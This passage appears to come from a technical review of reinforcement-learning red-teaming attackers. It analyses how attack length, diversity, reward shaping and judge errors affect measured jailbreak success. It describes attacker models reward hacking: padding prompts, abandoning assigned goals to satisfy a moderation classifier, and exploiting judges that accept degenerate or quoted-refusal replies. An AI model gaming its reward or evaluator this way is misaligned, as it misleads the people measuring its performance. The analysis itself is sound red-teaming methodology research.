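The last column compares the average distance between attacks on the same behaviour with the untrained attacker's average. Distance is measured between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

At roughly four characters per token, the untrained attacker wrote about 55 tokens and the longest-writing trained attacker about 110. The attackers could therefore have written less, and on average they stayed well below the 300-token cap.

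Rewards were sparse at the start of these runs, which could in theory keep an attacker producing short attacks. Each of the first three batches in a run contained only 40 to 82 successes among 1,536 attacks. If the earliest successes did favour short attacks, the effect did not last.

Tava doesn't report success rates by length, so it is unclear whether attacks grew because longer ones succeeded more often. Clipping and repeated steps on each batch could also have affected length.

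A change of strategy does not seem to explain why attacks grew longer. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14% of successes in the first three batches to 63% in the last three. But late successes with this framing averaged 383 characters, compared with 370 for attacks that asked for the content in another format and 397 for all other strategies. Hypothetical framing made up 65% of late successes in Run 2, where attacks grew least, and 38% in Run 3, where they grew most. The strategy labels are approximate because they were assigned by an automated comparison of embeddings.

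### What the checks for degenerate attacks could catch

In its measurements, Tava counted an attack as valid if it had at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters and did not open with a stock refusal. The reward formula, however, contains only the judge's verdict, so an attack under 20 characters that fooled the judge could apparently still have earned a reward.

Only 280 of the 110,592 attacks that the three runs produced in training (0.25%) failed the check, including any that were too long or were refusals. This figure follows from Tava's companion study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, which counts 110,312 valid attacks.

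There was also a rule for stopping a degenerate run, which Tava fixed before training. A run would end if any of these conditions held:

- More than 20% of the training attacks were invalid in each of the last three batches.
- The attacker had at some point succeeded on at least half of the test behaviours within eight tries, but had succeeded on no more than 10% of them at each of the last four checkpoints.
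- Each of the last six batches had fewer than 64 attacks to learn from, counting only attacks in groups that contained both successes and failures.

No run met any of the conditions. No run came close to meeting the first, because 20% of a single batch is 307 attacks, and all three runs together produced fewer invalid attacks than that.

However, the rule would miss some kinds of length collapse. An attacker that settled on 30-character attacks would keep running as long as the judge accepted enough of them, whether or not they worked. The length data are better evidence against such a collapse. An average can hide a minority of very short attacks, but of the 5,616 successes in the last three batches of all runs, only 111 fell in the shortest of Tava's three length bands and 491 in the middle one.

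### The companion study

In the companion study, Tava started three more runs from the same untrained attacker, whose attacks averaged 221 characters. One run repeated the earlier procedure, one kept the target fixed, and one halved the attacker's learning rate. The table shows the results after 24 updates, again scored against the original target.

| Condition | Average length in characters | Successful attacks | Diversity relative to the start |
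|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure as before | 311 | 84% | 55% |
| Fixed target | 418 | 67% | 52% |
| Half the learning rate | 367 | 53% | 71% |

Attacks nearly doubled in length against the fixed target, so an attacker can start writing more even when its target doesn't adapt. The run with the shortest attacks had the highest success rate, so writing more was evidently not the only way to improve, though longer attacks may have worked better within each run.

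The differences between the conditions could be due to chance. Each condition had one run, and the three earlier runs, which all used the same procedure, ended at lengths from 258 to 431 characters. All three new results fall within that range.

These six runs can't show whether standard GRPO would have produced shorter attacks, because none of them used a sequence-mean loss. They also used the same attacker model, target model, judge and benchmark, and one author carried out both studies. Training might have collapsed without Tava's other precautions, which included skipping batches with little to learn from, limiting the number of attacks per update, raising the learning rate gradually and clipping large changes.

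The 300-token cap could not have stopped attacks from shrinking, but it could have limited the growth of the longest ones, so the averages may understate how long the attacks would have been without it.

### Losing variety without losing length

An attacker can become repetitive without writing shorter attacks. For example, it might write nearly the same 400-character attack for every behaviour. Attacks can also be short but varied, as when an attacker writes many different five-word attacks. Short attacks have to be repetitive only when they are extremely short, because there is just one empty attack and relatively few attacks of one or two tokens.

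In Tava's runs, variety fell while length rose. The companion study attributes much of this loss of variety to attacks opening the same way. Over the last four updates, a single four-word opening began 83% to 88% of the attacks in each batch under the usual procedure and 80% to 92% with the fixed target. With half the learning rate, the share was 62% to 77%. Attacks on the same behaviour still shared about as few three-word sequences as at the start of training. The attacks had converged on an opening and a general approach, but their wording continued to vary.

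At first, the attacker succeeded without this convergence. After eight updates under the usual procedure, it succeeded on 92% of the test behaviours within eight tries, and its attacks were still about 10% more diverse than at the start. Diversity did not fall below three quarters of its starting value until the 16th update.

The diversity measure is sensitive to length. Even before training, long attacks were closer together than short ones. In the first study, the average distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. Longer attacks would therefore have lowered measured diversity somewhat even if the attackers' ideas had stayed just as varied.

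Tava compared attacks of similar length to check this. The three runs then kept 72%, 67% and 71% of their diversity instead of 64%, 60% and 62%, which suggests that length accounts for about a fifth of the measured loss. The adjustment is incomplete because the longest length band has no upper limit and held at least 92% of the late pairs in Runs 1 and 3. In the companion study, a similar adjustment removed between a tenth and nearly half of the loss, depending on the run.

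Because shorter attacks tend to lie further apart, the same sensitivity could keep measured diversity steady while an attacker whose attacks were shrinking repeated itself more. Tava's measure also leaves out invalid attacks, including any under 20 characters, and behaviours with fewer than two valid attacks. Tava partly guards against this by counting a run as having lost diversity only if valid attacks also cover at least 90% of behaviours and no more than 5% of attacks are invalid.

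The timing of the stop is another reason for caution about the size of the loss in the first study. Tava ended training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that diversity had fallen below three quarters of its starting value in all three runs. Stopping at that point can make the loss look more certain than it is. Tava did not give length as a reason for stopping.

### Attackers trained with other losses

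*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the sequence-mean run missing from Tava's studies. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen attacker with a loss that, as written, divides each output's terms by that output's length. The attacker was first fine-tuned on 2,000 example attacks, then trained to stay on its objective and vary its attacks. Success against a target counted towards the reward only in the last stage.

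The paper doesn't report a length trend for this attacker, and one would be hard to interpret. The attacker writes a plan before the attack, and the loss divides by their combined length. Total output could shrink because the plans, which the target never sees, got shorter. The reward also included a bonus for attacks that differed from others in the group. The last stage began with versions of the target that Guo and colleagues had deliberately made less safe, which made early successes more frequent.

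Red-Bandit's training differs in almost all of these respects. Ziakas and colleagues trained ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one for each style of attack, such as slang or role play. They used the Dr. GRPO variant with no divergence penalty. Their reward was also binary, but it came from a safety classifier that scored the attacker's prompt, not the target's answer.

This kind of judge could encourage short outputs, because the attacker earns the full reward if the classifier marks its prompt as unsafe, and simply restating the assigned behaviour might be enough. The published examples range from one sentence to a short paragraph, but a few selected examples can't show the average length or whether it changed.

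The table sets out the settings most relevant to length. A blank means that the paper gives no trend.

| Study | Loss normaliser | Divergence penalty coefficient | Length limit in tokens | Change in average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tava, first study | Constant, 300 | 0.005 | 300 | 217 → 410, 222 → 258, 209 → 431 |
| Tava, companion study | Constant, 300 | 0.005 | 300 | 221 → 311, 418 and 367 |
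| Guo and colleagues | Output's own length | 0.01, then 0.04 | 512 when testing the attacker | |
| Ziakas and colleagues | Dr. GRPO, constant not stated | None | 256 | |

All the divergence penalties in the table are part of the loss, so none of these studies tests a penalty in the reward, which is the kind most likely to shorten attacks.

A divergence penalty may still help keep an attacker's outputs usable. When Zheng and colleagues removed the penalty from one of the methods in RedRFT, the combined score for toxicity and novelty changed little. The score dropped sharply when they also removed low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. This shows that the attacker needed at least one of the two, but not that it needed both, as they conclude. Because attacks were capped at ten tokens, the experiment can't show how either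 one affects length.

### The missing comparison

No attacker in the main results of these papers collapsed to very short outputs. The clearest collapses elsewhere were in question-answering models. The nearest case among attackers is the experiment by Kwon and colleagues in which a minimum on the summed log-probability led to shorter attacks, but there the sum was part of the reward. The lack of a reported attacker collapse is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because papers tend to describe the settings that worked, and a developer who saw a collapse might change the settings and start again.

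Paired constant-normaliser and sequence-mean runs from the same random starts could extend Tava's fixed-target run and test the losses directly. Average length alone would not be enough, because it could stay level while successful attacks got shorter and failed ones got longer. The share of attacks under 20 characters and the share that reach the length cap would show whether a minority had become degenerate.

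Such a test would need more runs than any of these studies had. In Tava's first three runs, attacks grew by 193, 36 and 222 characters, a standard deviation of about 100. If that spread is typical, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 100 characters would require about 17 runs with each loss. A difference of 200 characters would require about six. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but they suggest that a single run with each loss would provide little evidence about whether the losses affect length differently.

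Analysing the attacks that Tava has already collected would be an easier first step. Comparing the lengths of successes and failures within each group would show whether longer attacks were earning more reward when the attackers began to write more. Dividing each attack's advantage by its length would also roughly indicate which attacks a sequence-mean loss would have favoured in those batches. This calculation couldn't show how the attacker would have changed afterwards, because a different update would have led it to write different attacks.

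## Shaping the reward to rule out degenerate attacks

Developers often try to prevent degenerate attacks by reward shaping, that is, adding terms to the reward or changing its form. But each common remedy can create a new way to earn reward without testing the target. The best-documented length term for an attacker, from OpenAI, penalises long attacks.

### Attackers that padded their prompts

Beutel and colleagues wanted attacks that were varied as well as successful. Their attacker, about the size of GPT-3.5, wrote a series of attacks on GPT-4 Turbo for each goal. From the second attack onwards, its reward included a diversity score based on

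1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attack

The full version of the method removes the part of each attack's embedding that reflects the goal before comparing the attacks, so the diversity score depends mainly on style and tactics. The attacker could easily raise this score by adding arbitrary text to the attacks without changing how they worked. Beutel and colleagues also considered short, simple attacks more valuable because real users are more likely to come across them.

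They therefore added a length factor. Let z be (length − 100) / 100, held between 0 and 1. The factor is then approximately

R_len = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(10(z − 0.5)))

| Attack length | Length factor |
|---|---|
| 100 or less | 1.00 |
| 125 | 0.96 |
| 150 | 0.75 |
| 175 | 0.54 |
| 200 or more | 0.50 |

(The formula doesn't specify characters or tokens.) The factor multiplies the other parts of the reward:

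R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_len

R_example measures how similar the attack is to a sample attack in the attacker's instructions. It applies only to the first attack in a series, and R_diversity applies only to later ones. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the terms so that the attacker would not neglect any of them. They kept the length factor above 0.5 because rewards close to zero hurt training and length mattered less than the other aims.

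This penalty is unlikely to cause a collapse to empty attacks. It gives no extra reward for shortening an attack from length 100 to length 10, and a long attack can make up for the penalty by scoring twice as well on the other terms. An attack with a success score of zero earns nothing at any length. If the length penalty were subtracted from the reward instead, short failures would score higher than long ones.

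The experiments show that a length penalty isn't enough to produce variety. When the goal was to elicit unsafe content, an attacker trained only on success and length succeeded 96% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.02. The full method succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.14. Every reinforcement-learning method in the comparison used the penalty, so the experiments don't show how much it changed length or variety.

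### When the size of a penalty stops mattering

A length penalty usually has a coefficient that sets its strength. In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel that coefficient.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used such a penalty to shorten the answers of models that solve mathematics problems. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

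1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of correct answers to the same question. The coefficient α lies between 0 and 1, so even a very long correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way used about half as many tokens on school arithmetic, with similar accuracy. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it used 16% fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate.

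Suppose an attacker has the same reward, and all four attacks in a group succeed. The table gives each attack's advantage for two values of α.

| Tokens | α = 0.1, no division | α = 0.4, no division | Either α, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.029 | +0.117 | +1.32 |
| 100 | +0.011 | +0.044 | +0.50 |
| 150 | −0.011 | −0.044 | −0.50 |
| 200 | −0.029 | −0.117 | −1.32 |

When every attack in a group succeeds, rewards differ only because of length. These differences and their standard deviation are both proportional to α, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels α. A coefficient of 0.001 would then push the attacker towards short attacks as hard as one of 0.4. Arora and Zanette avoid this by comparing each reward with the average of the others in its group and not dividing by the standard deviation.

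The coefficient keeps most of its effect in groups that contain both successes and failures. If a 50-token attack and a 200-token attack succeed and two others fail, the successes' advantages after the division differ by about 0.10 when α is 0.1 and 0.45 when α is 0.4. The cancellation therefore matters most for behaviours that the target resists least. Under a plain binary reward, a group containing only successes gives the attacker no learning signal, but with the penalty it pushes the attacker strongly toward shorter attacks.

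A penalty subtracted from every attack's reward has the same problem in groups where all the attacks fail. In the earlier example of a drift penalty inside the reward, the shortest of four failures had an advantage of 1.34, and halving the penalty would not change that.

Arora and Zanette's penalty also has no fixed length below which it stops favoring shorter successes. It compares each success with the current average length, so even when all the successes become shorter, the shortest still gets the highest reward. Normally, answers that are too short start to fail, which limits the shrinking, but that limit disappears if a judge wrongly accepts nearly empty attacks. The OpenAI penalty is safer in this respect because it doesn't change below a length of 100.

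### Length floors and length bonuses

The simplest protection against empty attacks is a floor, which sets the reward to zero for any attack shorter than a minimum length. Tava's 20-character rule could serve as one, although Tava used it for measurement and left it out of the reward.

A minimum prompt length removes the reward for empty attacks, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the judge accepts the target's reply to a meaningless 20-character prompt as readily as its reply to an empty one, the attacker can still earn reward by padding its prompts to the minimum. A high minimum would also discard short attacks that really succeed.

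A bonus for each token creates a different problem. Suppose the reward is

R + 0.005 × number of tokens

A failed attack of 300 tokens then earns 1.5, while a successful one of 50 tokens earns 1.25, so the attacker can earn more by writing long failures. A smaller bonus would make the short success earn more, but when every attack in a group fails, dividing by the standard deviation would again cancel the bonus's size and favour the longest attack.

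Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids changing which outputs are best. The developer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every unfinished text. Each new token then earns an extra reward of

Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before the token)

(If the program discounts later rewards by a factor γ, it multiplies the first term by γ.) Over a whole attack, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the starting potential. The method requires every finished attack to have a potential of zero, so all attacks written from the same instruction receive the same total extra reward, and the best attacker under the original reward remains the best.

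A length bonus would become potential-based shaping if the potential were, for example, 0.005 times the number of tokens so far. A 200-token attack would gain 1.0 in reward while the attacker wrote it, then lose 1.0 when it stopped. An ordinary length bonus is never subtracted at the end, so it can change which attack earns the most reward.

Standard GRPO gives each attack a single total reward. If potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every total, subtracting the group average removes it and training doesn't change. The shaping can help only where the program credits tokens separately, as PPO does with a critic. It then acts like a baseline at each point in the text and may reduce noise if Φ predicts success well.

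Nor does it protect against a faulty judge. If an empty attack earns the most reward before shaping, it still does afterwards.

### Checks on the attack's form

A format check gives a low reward to any output from which the program can't extract an attack. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA found that one such scheme worked best in validation tests:

- −0.2 for a badly formatted output
- 0 for a well-formatted attack that fails
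- 1 for a well-formatted attack that succeeds

This scheme can give the attacker a training signal before its first success. Each group has five outputs. If four are failed attacks and the fifth is badly formatted, the four failures each get an advantage of 0.5 and the badly formatted output gets −2.0. A binary reward would give all five an advantage of zero. Dividing by the standard deviation again makes the size of the penalty irrelevant in such a group, so −0.01 would have the same effect as −0.2.

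In earlier experiments, they compared this scheme with rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1 and found no substantial difference. This is unsurprising because GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward, which cancels any constant shift, so rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1 are equivalent to −0.2, 0 and 0.8.

The exact values matter more when the reward contains another term. Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity term that rewarded attacks for being unlike a reference set written by the untrained attacker. They list rewards of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 for these experiments, although elsewhere in the paper the best configuration has a top reward of 1. Adding the term to the best configuration made training collapse, and the attacker then rarely succeeded even on the kinds of goals it had trained on. In another configuration, with a different target and judge and less training, the term improved diversity and success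 on new kinds of goals but slightly reduced success on familiar ones.

They do not explain the collapse. The reward for success may have been too small. They gave both terms equal weight, so a successful attack with an average similarity of 0.5 to the reference set would earn 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, while a failed, off-topic attack with a similarity of 0.1 would earn −0.1. With a top reward of 1, the successful attack would earn 0.5. Reward size can't be the whole explanation, because the same values worked in the other configuration. Each result also comes from a single run.

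Format checks can also target more specific failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers in multi-turn training often answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target. They set the prompt's quality score to zero if it contains signs of an answer, such as code blocks, headings or numbered lists. The check takes little compute and doesn't rely on a language model judge, but it would penalise a real attack that uses a numbered list and could miss an answer written as ordinary prose. The check also doesn't change the separate success score.

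### Keeping the assigned goal

A well-formatted attack may still fail to test the intended behaviour. Padmakumar and colleagues saw this when they trained attackers on one goal at a time, with simple automatic detectors as judges. The malware detector checked only whether the target's reply contained code. The attacker learned to make vague requests for code, and the replies counted as successes even though the requests were too ambiguous to test for malware.

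A simple, unspecific prompt earned the reward here, which is close to the degenerate attack we would expect if the suspicion about short outputs is right. The researchers later trained on many goals at once and had a language model judge each reply with five yes-or-no questions written for that goal. They found no significant examples of reward hacking, and the attacks were more detailed. But they had changed several parts of the training together, so the improvement can't be credited to the questions alone.

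A question about the goal is less effective when the attacker can earn reward without satisfying it. To elicit unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues averaged two scores:

R_success = 0.5 × goal score + 0.5 × general harm score

The judge model provided the goal score, and OpenAI's moderation classifier provided the general score. The attackers mostly optimised the general score and largely ignored their goals. The single-step version met its assigned goal in 15% of cases, although the moderation classifier counted 89% of its attacks as successful. The two multi-step versions met their goals in only 3% of cases.

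An average allows this substitution because a high score on one part makes up for a zero on the other. Suppose an off-goal attack scores 0 for the goal and 0.9 for general harm, while an on-goal attack scores 0.4 for both. The off-goal attack has the higher average, 0.45 to 0.40. Multiplying the scores would reverse the order, giving 0 for the off-goal attack and 0.16 for the on-goal attack. But if nearly every early attack has a goal score close to zero, the product is also close to zero, and the reward becomes sparse again. In the prompt-injection experiments, the goal score was the only measure of success, and the problem did not appear.

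A reward can also compare the attack with the request it came from. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model to play both attacker and target. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, while a harmless one should look suspicious but remain harmless. The attacker's total reward is

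R = R_harm + R_refusal + R_format + R_faithfulness

The last term adds a fixed amount if the original and rewritten requests are both harmful or both harmless, and subtracts the same amount otherwise. Similarly, the format term adds a fixed amount if the program can separate the attacker's private reasoning from its prompt, and subtracts that amount if it can't. The refusal term rewards the attacker when the target refuses a harmless request or fails to refuse a harmful one.

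The next table shows why the faithfulness term is useful. It assumes that the attacker starts with a harmful request, each term is worth 1, and the attacker's refusal reward is the opposite of the target's. It leaves out the format term.

| Rewritten request and reply | Without faithfulness | With faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, target complies | +2 | +3 |
| Harmful, target refuses | −2 | −1 |
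| Harmless, target refuses | 0 | −1 |
| Harmless, target answers normally | −2 | −3 |

Without the faithfulness reward, an attacker facing a strong target earns more by making the request harmless and provoking a needless refusal than by failing at its assigned task. Adding the reward makes the two outcomes earn the same, and a larger one would make abandoning the task earn less than failing at it.

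The comparison covers only the general class of the request, so the attacker still receives the full faithfulness reward if it replaces one harmful request with another that the target resists less. That is adequate for the purpose Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe, giving the target a balanced mix of prompts so that it doesn't learn to refuse too much. Measuring success on a particular behaviour requires a more specific check.

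### Combining scores without losing one

Developers who add checks to the reward must also decide how much each one should count. If the scores are simply added together, a score that varies little within a group has little influence after the total is divided by its standard deviation. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, instead normalises each score separately, as standard GRPO does with a single reward, then takes a weighted sum and normalises it again across the whole batch. The attacker has one score for success and another for the quality of its prompt. Attackers that reason before writing have a third, which falls to zero if the model decides against doing the task while reasoning and also favours concise reasoning.

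Normalising each score separately keeps a minor score from disappearing, but it can also magnify trivial differences. In this invented group, only attack A succeeds, and the quality scores are almost equal. The last two columns give the advantages within the group, with equal weights and before normalisation across the batch.

| Attack | Success | Prompt quality | Scores added first | Scores normalised separately |
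|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| B | 0 | 0.82 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0.82 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0.84 | −0.55 | 0.84 |

Attack D failed, but training would reinforce it more than the successful attack because its prompt scored 0.04 higher for quality. If the judge of prompt quality slightly favours long text, this procedure could turn that preference into strong pressure towards longer prompts. A lower weight on quality would reduce the problem.

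The evidence for separate normalisation comes from the targets that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained alongside their attackers. Without separate normalisation, one set of test attacks succeeded against those targets 30.4% of the time on average, compared with 21.8% for the full method, and the standard deviation across three runs rose from 5.4 to 14.9 percentage points. These results suggest that separate normalisation makes the targets safer, but three runs with that much spread can't firmly establish it. They also provide little direct evidence about whether the attackers' prompts were degenerate.

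Even with separate scores, AdvGRPO's attackers converged on a narrow set of approaches. Two methods for keeping token choices more random did not solve this, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding a reward for new strategies. OpenAI's experience with padding shows that such a reward would need to distinguish new strategies from extra text.

### Graded rewards

A graded, or dense, reward gives partial credit to attacks that come close to succeeding. It can provide a training signal in groups where a binary reward would give every attack zero, so the attacker depends less on a few early successes.

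In standard GRPO, this signal can be misleadingly strong. If four failed attacks score 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a single success in a group of four gets under a binary reward. This helps if the higher score reflects real progress. If it reflects noise or a superficial feature of the reply, the attacker learns from a scoring error.

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) identifies dense rewards as one of the main drivers of successful attacks. The learning agent, which is not a language model, chooses among a few ways of rewriting a prompt, and a separate model does the writing. The dense reward is the average similarity between the target's replies and reference answers, while the sparse reward is 1 if the similarity exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

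The table shows the percentage of successful attacks against four targets, averaged over five runs.

| Target | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 32.4 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 31.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 63.1 | 46.4 |
| Tiny Aya | 59.2 | 49.4 |

Without an added safety filter, the dense reward did better than the sparse one on only two of the four targets, and its gains there were smaller than its losses on the others. It did better in every combination of target and filter, where successes should be rarer. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that dense rewards help when a target refuses often and can hurt when the partial score is a poor guide to success. The results with filters support this. The results without them fit less well, because the sparse reward worked better on Qwen3, even though unmodified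 harmful prompts had succeeded less often against it than against the larger Llama model before training.

They also tested adding a bonus of 10 or 20 to the dense reward when similarity first passed a threshold. The bonus produced no measurable gain on any target, and on Qwen3 the agent did slightly better without it.

Similarity to a reference answer is also an imperfect measure of success. Mohammedalamen and colleagues warn that some of their reference answers may be refusals, in which case the reward would favour prompts that make the target refuse. Their measure of success excludes replies containing common refusal phrases, but the training reward doesn't.

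## Whether degenerate short attacks inflate or deflate measured success

Degenerate attacks raise the measured success rate if the judge wrongly counts the target's replies to them as successes, and usually lower it if the judge does not. Either way, they reveal little about how well the target would resist a better attacker.

### Three success rates

The judged success rate is the share of attacks that the judge accepts. The attacker's true success rate is the share that really make the target carry out the assigned behaviour. The target's vulnerability is the true success rate that a competent attacker would reach against it. Developers normally observe only the judged rate. It equals the average reward from a judge that gives 1 or 0, so it follows the same formula:

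judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is another name for its false acceptance rate.

Suppose an attacker has collapsed to short, mostly useless attacks and truly succeeds 5% of the time. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the measured success rate is 23.5%, and only about one in five of the attacks judged successful truly succeeded. If the judge has the same sensitivity but no false positives, the measured rate is 4.5%. That is close to this attacker's true rate, but it makes the target look too safe if a competent attacker would succeed 30% of the time and have a measured rate of 27% with the same judge.

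Both errors can affect the same result. A judged rate of 23.5% is nearly five times the attacker's true rate of 5%, yet still below the target's vulnerability of 30%. Correcting the judge's errors would make the estimate accurate for the attacker but move it further from the target's vulnerability.

Degenerate attacks raise the judged rate if the judge accepts replies to them more often than replies to the attacks they replace, and lower it if the judge accepts them less often. Suppose the competent attacker, with its judged rate of 27%, starts leaving half its attacks empty, and none of the empty ones works. If the judge accepts 10% of the replies to empty attacks, the judged rate falls to 18.5%. If it accepts 50%, the judged rate rises to 38.5%. The true rate drops from 30% to 15% in both cases.

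### How far judges' errors move the rate

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compared automated judges with people on 1,361 replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases scored the replies 0.48 higher than people did on average. StrongREJECT, the paper's own judge, checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. Its scores averaged only 0.01 higher than people's. Scores from OpenAI's moderation classifier averaged 0.16 lower than people's.

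The phrase search failed partly because many jailbreaks made targets more willing to answer but worse at answering. To test this, Souly and colleagues tried the jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would answer without them. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of this model's answers. An empty attack can also produce a useless reply without a refusal, simply because the target has nothing to refuse.

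More recent studies provide enough data to estimate both kinds of error. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 replies. One author labelled 48 of those replies as successes. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on two sets of replies. The harder set contained no outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 of its 330 replies as successes. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a language-model judge with people on 500 replies from audio models.

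The table uses these results to calculate the judged rate of an attacker whose true rate is 5%. Mu's figures are for the harder set, and their sensitivities follow from the other reported scores.

| Judge | Comparison | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Judged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Wan and colleagues | 56% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI moderation classifier | Wan and colleagues | 27% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
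| Llama Guard 3 | Wan and colleagues | 94% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | Wan and colleagues | 85% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| JADES, which scores parts of the request separately | Mu | 92% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict | Mu | 75% | 12% | 15% |
| Language-model judge | *SARSteer* | 98% | 14% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier lowers the measured success rate because it misses nearly half of the real successes. The other judges raise it, some only slightly. The moderation classifier comes close to the true rate only because its false positives nearly offset the successes it misses. It labeled 58 of the original replies as successes, compared with 48 in the human labels, but only 13 appeared in both. An attacker trained on those verdicts would therefore be rewarded mostly for failed attacks.

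A judge's false-positive rate also depends on the replies it scores. The phrase search did well for Wan and colleagues because most failures were plain refusals. It did much worse in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) on an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It counted 96% of 150 cases as successes, while a Qwen model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted 2.7%. In a review of 50 replies from one target, 31 only translated the request back into English. The rates in the table are therefore not a reliable guide to how judges score replies to degenerate attacks.

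Human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) rated 6,642 replies that a version of StrongREJECT had accepted, and judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper gives 22% as the share that were harmless, but its counts show that this is the harmful share.) Four other judges performed near chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

The paper concludes that safety judges are on average barely better than a coin flip at assessing attacks. That conclusion is too broad, because the sample left out every reply the first judge had rejected, including the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. The sample also can't show how many real successes that judge missed. But the low share of real successes in the sample is plausible, because one of the attacks tried up to 10,000 times per request. If only 0.3% of attempts truly succeed, a judge with 90% sensitivity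 and a 1% false-positive rate will be wrong about nearly four in five of the replies it accepts.

People also find some replies hard to classify. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 replies and settled their disagreements, but still considered 108 ambiguous or only partly compliant. GPT-4o agreed with them on 103 of the other 132. The sample was chosen to include many replies on which automated judges disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary replies may be lower.

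### Short prompts and repeated text

None of these error rates separates short attacks from long ones. The closest evidence is about the length of the target's reply. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by HarmBench's developers that measured success falls as the target writes more tokens, and suggest that judge error may vary with reply length. They also describe a judge that accepted replies consisting only of special tokens, such as an end-of-text marker, until researchers filtered them out. This doesn't show that short attacks cause nearly empty replies.

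The information a judge receives partly indicates how it would score degenerate attacks. If an empty prompt gets a friendly greeting, a search for refusal phrases would count the greeting as a success. The moderation classifier would probably reject the greeting, but it receives only the reply, so it could count harmful text as a success even if the text has nothing to do with the assigned behaviour. StrongREJECT is instructed to compare the reply with the request and treat a reply with no relevant content as a refusal. An attacker that collapses to empty prompts should therefore score high with the phrase search and near zero with StrongREJECT.

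In the Stanford student report *Automated Red Teaming using Reinforcement Learning*, Villalta, Lopez and Correa trained a model to choose how a second model should edit attacks over several turns. The target model sometimes repeated parts of the prompt, and the judge, WildGuard, marked the repetition as unsafe. In one conversation, the judge missed an early reply that partly complied with a request about a weapon, then rewarded later replies that repeated explicit text from the prompt. The judge therefore both missed a success and credited false ones in the same conversation. The students don't count such cases, so their report can't show whether the errors raised or lowered the overall success rate.

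*Agentic Security* (2026) reports that most of the responses that one testing program counted as successes were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. This error can't raise the measured success of empty prompts, because they give the target no harmful text to repeat. It favours prompts that state the harmful request openly, whether short or long.

### What repeated attempts add

Many studies count an attack on a behaviour as successful if any of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

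1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds 57% of the time. If the eight attempts are copies of one attack and all have the same outcome, the chance stays at 10%. An attacker that collapses to a single attack can therefore keep the same success rate per attempt while finding far fewer of the target's weaknesses. This is less of a problem if the target samples its replies at random, because copies of the same attack can then have different outcomes.

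The formula also overstates success when behaviours differ in difficulty. If attacks work 20% of the time on half the behaviours and never on the rest, the average is still 10%, but eight attempts succeed on only 42% of behaviours.

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success. The collapsed attacker in the first example has a true success rate of 5% and a judged rate of 23.5%. Over eight independent attempts, these rates rise to 34% and 88%. Varying the attacks can inflate the judged rate further. If the judge wrongly accepts 20% of replies to useless attacks, eight copies with a single shared outcome produce a false success on 20% of behaviours, compared with 83% for eight different useless attacks if the judge's errors are independent.

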